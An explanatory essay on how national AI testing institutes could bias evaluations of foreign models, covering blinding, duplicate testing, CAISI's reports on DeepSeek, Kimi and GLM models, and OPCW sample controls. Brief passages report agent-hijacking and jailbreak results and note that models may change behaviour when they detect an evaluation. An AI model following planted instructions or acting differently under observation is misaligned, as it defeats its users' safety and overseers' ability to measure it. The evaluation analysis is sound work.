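# Blinding, duplicate testing and multinational teams as safeguards against biased national evaluations of AI models

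## How a national test of an AI model can be biased, and three safeguards

Several governments run institutes that test advanced AI models, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff give a model sets of tasks, such as finding flaws in software or answering graduate-level biology questions, and report what it can do and what harm it could cause. These governments have a stake in the results, because they want their own developers to do well and they compete with states whose models they test. National bias is a systematic shift in a test result that depends on the nationality of the developer or the tester. Three safeguards against it are older than AI testing: hiding the identity of a product's maker from the testers, having laboratories in several countries run the same test, and mixing nationalities on the testing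 team.

### Why the question arises now

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. It also asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the appeal is not binding and creates no agency. The United States,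 China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

On 9 November, President Macron of France gathered governments and companies in support of the Paris Call, which backs independent assessments and a public directory of non-sensitive results. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for AI risk "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

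A new institution would need test results, and much of the skill to produce them is in the national institutes. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed a treaty under which a network of national institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development. Political leaders seem to think along similar lines. Libnanews reported that at the Paris meeting, the British prime minister offered the expertise of AISI and the Japanese prime minister cited that of Japan's institute.

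The nearest thing to such a network is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the new name in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten after the Network's 2026 meeting in Seoul. China is not a member, so an agency that relied on this group would have an American institute among its testers but no Chinese one. The American institute, CAISI, already publishes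 evaluations of Chinese models.

### Five stages, and how bias could enter each

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces CAISI's draft guidance, which has three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Bias is easier to trace if the process is divided into five steps: choosing the model version and access, choosing tasks, elicitation, scoring, and reporting. In the invented examples below, the institute of a country called Norland tests two models: Larch, from a Norland company, and Rowan, from a company in the rival country of Sudland.

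Models with the same name can differ, so the choice of version and access comes first. A developer may supply a pre-release version, or one without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. If the developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the institute can run a copy on its own machines. The International Network's own guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that providers may serve one underlying model with materially different capabilities. Some cut the context length, meaning the amount of text the model can take in at once, and some store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Evaluators who host a model themselves run a particular risk of testing a degraded copy. Developers have leverage here too: Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe case-by-case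 contracts, rarely public, under which companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. *In Norland, Larch's maker sends its best version and an engineer to install it. The testers download Rowan and run a compressed copy, which costs it eight points.*

Evaluators choose tasks by defining what they want to measure and then looking for benchmarks that measure it. The NAAIMES guide lists two common traps: a benchmark on which all strong models already score near the top, and one whose questions a developer has used in training, which inflates its model's score. *Norland's institute wants to measure skill at office work and takes 300 public tasks, all about Norland tax forms. Larch's maker has trained on similar material for years, and Larch wins by 18 points.* That choice of tasks could be defensible for a Norland ministry deciding which model to buy.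 The institute introduces bias when it reports the 18-point lead as a difference in general ability.

Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw the best performance from a model. It matters a great deal. Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in five. If the attempts are independent, and one success in ten tries counts as a pass, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, against 20% with a single try. Prompt wording also moves results considerably, as Scholefield and colleagues note in describing evaluation as an immature science. The NAAIMES guide therefore recommends separating the tasks on which testers tune their prompts (typically 70 to 80% of the set) from those that produce the reported score. It calls for identical scoring criteria across models but allows prompts and settings to differ, since a prompt that suits one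 model may fail on another. That freedom is reasonable, and it is also where unequal effort is easiest to miss. *Norland's testers spend three weeks tuning prompts for Larch, with its engineers on the telephone, and an afternoon on Rowan.*

Scoring leaves little room for judgement when a program can check the answer. Open-ended answers need a person or another AI model to mark them against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The NAAIMES guide asks evaluators to check the grader for bias, to compare an AI grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample, and to consider using several graders and measuring how far they agree. *A Norland grader marks answers about a toxin from 0 to 10 for practical help to an attacker, with 4 as the threshold for "dangerous". Two answers give the same general chemistry and no quantities. Knowing which model wrote which, the grader gives Larch a 3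 and Rowan a 5.*

At the reporting stage, the institute decides which results to publish, how prominently, and how to describe their uncertainty. Some secrecy is legitimate. AISI summarises a Canadian argument for maximum transparency that still withholds sensitive chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber material. But an institute could use the same permission to hide an embarrassing result, and Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely lets outsiders tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. *Norland's institute correctly finds that hidden malicious instructions hijack Larch in 31% of attempts and Rowan in 34%. It announces in a press release that Rowan obeys a third of malicious instructions, and it keeps Larch's figure confidential.*

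The direction of the bias depends on the purpose of the test. Careless elicitation makes a model look weak in a test of usefulness, which harms its maker, but safe in a test of dangerous abilities. An institute that wanted to damage a rival would put little effort into testing the rival's model for usefulness and a lot into testing it for dangerous abilities. A record of great effort on a foreign model therefore doesn't settle whether the institute treated it fairly.

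The NAAIMES guide deals mainly with automated tests of capability. It does not cover methods such as assessments by subject experts and attempts by people to break a model's safeguards. Testers using these methods make many more decisions during the test, which probably leaves more room for bias.

### Bias, chance, fraud and values

A simple breakdown of a test score helps to separate national bias from its neighbours:

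score = ability under the agreed conditions + the institute's general strictness + national bias + random error

Random error comes from the luck of which questions the testers ask and from variation in the model's answers. According to the NAAIMES guide, answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how providers batch requests. If a model gets about 60% of 100 questions right, the standard error of its score is about 5 percentage points, and that of the difference between two such models is about 7, so a 10-point gap could easily be luck. With 10,000 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.7. In AI 800-3, NIST analysed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that generalised linear mixed models, which estimate several sources of variation together, often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Neither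 larger tests nor better statistics remove national bias. If testing a compressed copy lowers Rowan's score by eight points, a larger test will still have that bias, but with a narrower margin of error.

Strictness that applies equally to every model is less worrying. An institute that scores every model five points too low will still rank them correctly, and the differences between scores within its report will still be accurate.

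Fraud is deliberate falsification, such as inventing scores, altering logs, or secretly swapping the model. It can serve a national interest, but national bias doesn't require dishonesty. Every Norland tester above might sincerely believe that the work was fair. Investigators look for fraud in the logs and the chain of custody. Bias needs a different remedy, because an honest log of a biased test shows only that the testers did what they reported.

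Institutes may also disagree openly about values. Suppose Norland's institute marks a model down for explaining how to organise an unauthorised protest, while Sudland's marks it down for refusing to. If each publishes its rule beforehand and applies it to every model, their scores will differ, but neither has shown national bias. An international agency could report both scores. There would be reason to suspect bias if Norland's institute adopted its rule after seeing that Rowan breaks it, or overlooked the same answer from Larch. Disagreements over values are likely to persist. Libnanews reported that, at the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

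### The three safeguards

Blinding means withholding information that could influence a test. An organiser can hide:

- from the tester, which model, developer or country is under test;
- from the grader, which model wrote an answer, and what score other graders gave it;
- from the developer, the test questions, and sometimes the date of the test or the tester's name;
- from the model, any sign that it is undergoing a test;
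- from the public, the questions, or the results until every institute has finished.

Identity blinding, which hides the model's identity from testers or graders, is the only kind of blinding that acts directly on national bias. Hiding the questions from the developer stops it from preparing the model for them. NIST has a programme that tests models on unseen data for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The NAAIMES guide gives a reason to hide the test from the model too, which is that a model's behaviour may shift when the input contains signs of an evaluation. Keeping the test secret from the public protects the questions but makes it harder for outsiders to check the institute's work. People often use "double-blind" for an arrangement in which the developer cannot see the test and the tester cannot see the weights. "Mutual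 secrecy" is a better name, since the tester may still know whose model it is.

Duplicate testing means that two or more institutes test the same model independently. It works even when nobody knows the correct scores. Say Norland's institute gives Larch 70 and Rowan 55, while Sudland's gives Larch 60 and Rowan 65. Norland has Larch ahead by 15 points and Sudland has Rowan ahead by 5. Comparing these gaps cancels out the models' real abilities and each institute's general strictness. If the institutes used the same versions, tasks and scoring rules, the 20-point difference between the gaps is national bias, random error or both. The calculation can't show how much of the difference comes from each institute. It would also fail if the second institute belonged to an ally of Norland with the same prejudice against Rowan, because the two institutes' results would agree. Members of the International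 Network have already run joint testing exercises. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, similarly asks companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish where their conclusions differ, though its rules on independence cover ties to companies and not to governments.

A multinational team is one testing team with members from several states. A Sudland engineer working alongside the Norlanders could object to the compressed copy of Rowan on the first day, whereas duplicate testing would reveal a discrepancy only afterwards. How well this safeguard works depends largely on who appoints the members and whether they can record a dissent.

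From these definitions alone, one would expect the safeguards to apply to the five stages as follows. Cases from arms control, sport, peer review and AI testing can show whether these expectations are correct.

| Stage | Identity blinding | Duplicate testing | Multinational team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and access | Hardly; someone must request the model by name | Partly; unequal copies produce a discrepancy | Yes, if members can inspect the copy and the contract |
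| Tasks | Yes, if testers choose before learning which models will take part | Only if the institutes choose separately | Yes; members can object to a slanted set |
| Elicitation | Yes, if the model stays anonymous through long use | Yes; unequal effort shows up in the scores | Partly; members see the effort but may not control the budget |
| Scoring | Yes; probably its strongest use | Yes, especially if both grade the same answers | Partly; members may still favour their own side |
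| Reporting | Hardly; the names return at publication | Yes, if both institutes publish | Yes, if dissenters can publish |

The safeguards may also conflict, because each additional institute or team member might recognise a disguised model or pass hidden questions to a developer at home.

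## The American government's tests of Chinese models

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it published at least five such evaluations, the last jointly with AISI. A motive for national bias does not prove that the results are biased, and CAISI published enough detail to investigate whether they are.

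### Five evaluations in ten months

In September 2025 CAISI compared three open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cyber security. That percentage is relative to the number of tasks V3.1 solved. A table that CAISI published later shows that Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the real software problems in SWE-Bench Verified and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a gap of 12 percentage points, or 22% more problems.

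The gaps in security were much larger. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on American frontier models to follow those instructions. With a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, did comparable work for 35% less money.

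The second evaluation, in December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. CAISI compared it with six of the earlier models on eight benchmarks. It scored below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on the cyber and software tasks. On CVE-Bench, for example, it scored 50.5%, against 65.6% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Opus 4. It did better in mathematics and science, where it beat Opus 4 on three benchmarks and scored highest of all seven models on SMT 2025, a set of hard school competition problems (93.1%, against 91.8% for GPT-5).

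DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in May 2026, in the report with the much-quoted finding that it lags the frontier by "about 8 months". CAISI (2026) ran the weights on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to rule out errors in the set-up. All the agents had the same software and the same token budgets. The scores, in per cent, were:

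| Benchmark | Access to the tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 32 (estimate from a subset) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (software) | CAISI only | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | ARC Prize Foundation, possibly some third parties | 46 | no result | 63 | 79 |
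| FrontierScience | Public | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |

CAISI used item response theory, a method from human exams, to reduce such scores to one number per model. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting the five domains equally. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about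 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. The American model closest to V4 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

In July 2026, CAISI published a longer report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall performance matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and that its cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The report called the model's safeguards and security "mixed". No publicly known hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2, and it refused most overtly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

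A few days later, the British and American institutes reported on Moonshot's Kimi K3, which they tested before Moonshot had released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

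### Objections to the measurements

The harshest criticism of the 2025 report came from Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford makes uncensored open models, so he has a stake of his own. He complains, among other things, that nobody outside the government can reproduce results from private benchmarks. CAISI's best defence of using them is that developers may have trained on the public ones. DeepSeek's V4 did relatively well on most public benchmarks and badly on the non-public ones. That pattern would appear if DeepSeek had trained on public questions, but also if CAISI had slanted its private ones.

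Some of the other scores help to decide between these explanations. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 badly on three benchmarks, and CAISI controls access to only one of them, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite programs in another language. Of the other two, ARC-AGI-2 belongs to an outside foundation and CTF-Archive is public. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, GLM-5.2 also trailed, scoring 21% against 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. I think the scores of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, are the strongest evidence. It fell from 73% on SWE-Bench Verified to 41% on PortBench, almost exactly as V4 did, so PortBench seems to be hard for weaker models from either country. Outsiders still can't check PortBench itself, or the private test sets behind the hijacking and safeguard results. In May CAISI promised an in-depth description of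 PortBench.

The cost comparisons depend on which American model CAISI chose. In 2025 a headline about "comparable U.S. models" rested on one small model. Hartford objected that CAISI gave no method, but Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes a full report in which CAISI explains the pairing and acknowledges its limits. For V4, CAISI stated that it excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Excluding expensive models removed rivals that would have made V4 look cheap, but excluding weaker ones removed cheap competitors. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Because this result favoured DeepSeek, the filter seems unlikely to have been designed to help American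 firms, though a comparison with several models would have been more informative.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report explains that it also ran the American and Chinese models under different conditions. For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards (filters around the model, as distinct from its own trained refusals), because refusals would have lowered their scores. For the safeguard tests, it switched them on. It tested the Chinese models without such filters both times, because someone who downloads the weights gets none. Each choice is defensible, but together the two sets of results show American models with a combination of skill and safety that the public cannot buy. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

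Hartford also says, incorrectly, that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. One of the four models it used for comparison, gpt-oss, is open. He is right that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. Its test looked only for Communist Party narratives, so it can't show that American models are politically neutral.

The censorship findings still measure something real. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed, on average, with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its question set, and warns against comparing these scores with the 2025 ones. A tester biased against Moonshot would presumably have marked the model down in every language, so the difference between languages probably comes from the model itself. A buyer who needs an accurate account of Chinese politics would want to know this.

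### Objections to the presentation

When NIST published the DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The report is more careful. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes its statement that including a model is not a claim that it is superior to any other, and that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". Lutnick's words can't have changed a score, but they give a foreign government reason to distrust the institute he oversees.

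The later releases have subtler problems. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1 and did not mention in its key findings that the Kimi model had beaten Opus 4 on three benchmarks. In the V4 report, CAISI says that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing results, which is good practice. But its chart sets DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks against only those from CAISI's suite on which V4 lagged. CAISI also read DeepSeek's data as a claim to match American models about two months old. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's paper as conceding a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months", so the real disagreement was smaller than the chart suggests. In CAISI's favour, the full scores are on the same pages, and its 2026 releases contain no ministerial boasts. CAISI opens its GLM-5.2 report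 by saying that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

It isn't obvious which way an institute eager to please its government would bias its results. Hartford thinks that Washington wants Chinese models to look bad so that fewer firms adopt them. But politicians can also find it useful for those models to look strong. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment and argues that their risks grow as they improve, in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". No reassuring test result could refute that last claim. The size of the gap between American and Chinese models has also become political, according to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She discusses an argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that American companies can slow down only by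 as much as they lead China. On that argument, a large measured lead would support caution at home, and a small one would support tighter export controls.

### Eight months beside other estimates

Most other estimates from 2026 are slightly shorter. The Council on Foreign Relations found DeepSeek's own figure broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the research group Epoch AI put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Opus 5.5, and that Mozilla put open-weight models in general three to six months behind the frontier. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that AISI estimated in July that the gap had shrunk from between six and ten months in 2025 to about four in some cases. AISI tested cyber skills, and its figure matches CAISI's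 finding that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in that field.

The sampling error in CAISI's estimate is probably small. American models gained about 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month, so the margin of 28 points around V4's score equals about half a month of progress. The choice of tasks matters far more. By CAISI's own account, V4 appears two months behind on DeepSeek's benchmarks and eight months behind on CAISI's. The weighting of the tasks also matters. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning that CAISI ran on V4, so it probably counted about as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together, and V4 did poorly on it. CAISI left it out of the GLM-5.2 evaluation. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 on seven of the eight benchmarks for which CAISI reports both scores, yet it matched an American model four months newer than the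 one V4 matched. Part of the apparent narrowing of the gap may therefore come from the change of tests.

The trend is more disputed. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder read CAISI's V4 chart as showing a widening gap and contrasted it with the index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, where the gap had stayed roughly constant. In its text, CAISI is more cautious and says only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months.

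### Chinese tests of American models

Official Chinese tests of American models, and official replies to CAISI, are much harder to find. The closest parallel is a pair of benchmarks examined by China Media Project, C-Eval and CMMLU, which Chinese developers often cite and which seem to come from university researchers rather than regulators. C-Eval criticises English-language tests for favouring the knowledge of the places that produce them, in effect accusing the West of national bias. Its own questions cover a university course on socialist morality, and the correct answer to one item is that Hong Kong's autonomy comes only from the central government.

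These questions are almost the opposite of CAISI's, since agreeing with the Party earns points on the Chinese test and loses them on CAISI's. But ChatGPT scored higher on Party ideology than a model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), so the Chinese test did not automatically favour Chinese models.

Chinese commentators have responded to American reports. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) is a translation of a report by an American think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which estimated that China was 3 to 12 months behind the United States. In a preface, the Chinese editors call the report a product of confrontational thinking, meant to justify suppressing China, and say that it does not represent objective fact, but they do not challenge its measurements.

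### What the safeguards would have changed

Another institute could repeat CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights. CAISI's tests of American models are harder to duplicate because agreements with developers give it special access. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that these agreements cover models before release and that developers often reduce or remove the safeguards. A Chinese institute would be unlikely to get the same access. Blinding would not have helped with the choice of version and access, but a Chinese member of CAISI's team could have pressed for a test of Z.ai's hosted service as well as the weights.

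A second institute would have helped most with the choice of tasks. If it had built its own hidden software test and found the same gap, the complaint about PortBench would be much weaker. Committing to a suite of tests in advance already gives some of the benefit of blinding, and outsiders could verify the commitment if CAISI deposited a sealed list beforehand. A mixed team would probably have insisted on political questions that embarrass Washington as well as Beijing. It would also have let a Chinese member see the private questions.

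Hiding the model's identity from testers might have made elicitation worse. Z.ai recommends a particular prompt for mathematics, and CAISI found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A tester who did not know the model's name could not have looked up that recommendation. A second institute's results would show how much such details matter. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report six days later, even though CAISI was involved in both.

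Much of the scoring was automatic, so a grader's opinion of China could have little effect on the mathematics or software results. Blinding would be more useful for the safeguard tests, where AI graders judged whether an answer complied with a malicious request, and for the political questions, provided that the answers did not reveal which model wrote them.

The joint report on Kimi K3 suggests that a second institute can improve reporting. It contains no political statement, and it discloses that its overall cyber estimate rests on a single benchmark. But AISI is an ally's institute and ran the tests jointly with CAISI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate evaluations would be. A multinational team with the right to publish a dissent could have challenged the one-sided chart in the V4 report, though Lutnick would still have written his own press statement.

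## Chemical weapons samples: two laboratories and hidden controls

Chemical weapons inspections have stronger safeguards than the joint British and American test of Kimi K3. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that its 193 member states comply. OPCW inspectors can do some chemical analysis on site, but for politically sensitive cases the organisation depends on national laboratories, many of which belong to armed forces or defence ministries. It therefore sends the same material to at least two of them, along with look-alike samples whose content it already knows.

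### The journey of a sample

Inspectors collect, for example, 250 grams of soil or 250 millilitres of water. According to an OPCW poster from about 2014, they then prepare eight portions. The inspected state gets one as a reference, which would let its own chemists check the result later. The inspectors analyse two on site and keep the other five in reserve. If the team leader wants outside laboratories to examine the material, he or she recommends this to the OPCW's Director-General.

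The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) is the most detailed public account of the remaining steps. It describes a rehearsal that winter, for which a laboratory in Singapore made an organic liquid containing a chemical from the treaty's lists of weapons and ingredients. The exercise leader split the liquid, sealed the vials and packed them in a container. The container travelled by cargo plane to Luxembourg, then by road with an escort to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands. Fibre-optic seals would have revealed any attempt to open it on the way.

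Meanwhile the leader had described the liquid over a secure telephone line, and the OPCW's chemists prepared two imitations. The control was a similar liquid with a known amount of a listed chemical added, and the blank was a similar liquid containing no listed chemical. When the container arrived, the chemists checked the seals and weights of the five vials from Singapore and locked two away. They packed each of the other three with one control and one blank, so that a laboratory would receive three vials it could not tell apart by looking. The OPCW also gives samples new codes before it distributes them (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024, *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory*).

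The three containers went to Britain, South Africa and the United States. A missing airport clearance held up the American one for three days. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an OPCW inspector from Zimbabwe was there to check the seals and weights again when it reached California. Each laboratory had 14 days to report, and the OPCW's chemists then compared the reports. All three laboratories had identified the chemical in the control, reported nothing in the blank, and found the same listed chemical in the liquid from Singapore. One also found a second listed chemical in that liquid after concentrating the sample considerably.

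The control catches a laboratory that misses chemicals, and the blank catches one that contaminates its samples or reports chemicals that aren't there. Together they also make cheating risky. Suppose a chemist wants to hide a finding that would embarrass the government, and analysis shows that two of the three vials contain something. If the chemist hides one finding at random, there is an even chance that it came from the control and the OPCW would notice. If the chemist hides both, the OPCW would certainly notice. A laboratory in another country also has the same material and may report the truth anyway. The controls protect less if the chemist can guess which vial holds the real sample.

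### How a laboratory earns and loses its place

Only OPCW-designated laboratories may analyse real samples. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, any laboratory in a member state can seek this status. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries as of 23 March 2026, with four of the laboratories temporarily suspended. Three years earlier, the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for Authentic Environmental Sample Analysis* (2023) listed 26 in 21 countries, with one suspended. Both lists cover laboratories designated for environmental samples, such as soil and water. Laboratories need a separate designation for blood and urine, and lose it if they fail a single later test, according to Defence Connect.

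For environmental samples, a laboratory needs accreditation under an international quality standard. It must have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples whose content only the organisers know. Its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. It must normally take a test every calendar year, but under a 2015 decision the OPCW can sometimes award an A to a laboratory that did not take one.

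Participants receive six samples and have 15 days to analyse them and report. Bekiroğlu Ataş, who runs Türkiye's designated laboratory, describes the six as two sets of three: a supposedly real sample, a control and a blank. The OPCW had recommended unmarked vials of all three kinds after its 2003 rehearsal. The most recent results, which the OPCW (2026) published in March, show how the grades work:

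| Grade | Meaning | Laboratories in the 58th test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Found all seven added chemicals, with sufficient data | 12 |
| B | Found all but one | 8 |
| C | Found more than half | 3 |
| D | Found less than half | 2 |
| F | Failed, for example by reporting a chemical that was not there | 0 |

Laboratories must support their correct answers with data. Hungary's laboratory named all seven chemicals but supplied too little data to support any of them, and received a D. Blum and Mamidanna (2014), in *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explain that a laboratory with a single false positive fails the test and loses its designation. This severity makes sense, because a false positive in a real case could amount to a false accusation against a state. The organisers also include misleading compounds. Livermore's chemists once had to work out the structure of a compound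 that another laboratory had made to confuse them. It contained sulphur, phosphorus and nitrogen and weighed about the same as a well-known nerve agent.

A suspended laboratory receives no real samples. The OPCW publishes the grades of every designated laboratory by name, and the four suspensions probably apply to laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, the only ones whose last three grades fall short. A laboratory can recover from a failing grade. A South Korean military laboratory got an F in 2020, earned an A, a B and another A in its next three tests, and was on the list in April 2023.

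A Spanish laboratory helped to evaluate the 58th test, and a South Korean one helped to prepare the samples. Rival states also grade one another, which is the most useful feature for countering national bias. A laboratory of China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences evaluated the autumn 2020 test, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. Livermore, which belongs to the American nuclear weapons complex, was among the 22 participants and received an A. It had graded other laboratories' reports in 2018. A hostile grader has little scope to mark unfairly, because the organisers know which chemicals they added and every participant has a code number. In the latest test, participants could also discuss the preliminary results and then had two weeks to comment on them.

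But these grades measure how well laboratories do when they know they are being tested. Both Chinese and both Russian laboratories have only As in their last three results, which shows that they can find a nerve agent, but not that they would report one if their own government had used it. A hidden control in a real case is somewhat better evidence, and in 2018 one such control became the subject of an international dispute.

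### The Salisbury samples

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia. It identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists, and asked the OPCW for an independent analysis. An OPCW team took samples and sent them to four designated laboratories. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* summarises the findings that the OPCW released on 12 April. Two laboratories confirmed that three people in hospital had been exposed to a toxic chemical, two others found it in environmental samples, and the results agreed with Britain's identification.

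Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read out parts of what he described as a report of 27 March from the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland, Reuters reported. He said the samples contained BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people for days, and a precursor used to make it. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), he also claimed that BZ had been in American and British arsenals and that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever developed it. TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* reports that he argued the victims' symptoms fitted BZ better and demanded to know why the OPCW had left the finding out.

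The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied on 18 April in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). He explained that the OPCW's own laboratory had put the precursor, known as 3Q, into the control sample, and that the two laboratories had reported finding it. Otherwise, he said, the precursor had "nothing to do with the samples collected by the OPCW Team in Salisbury".

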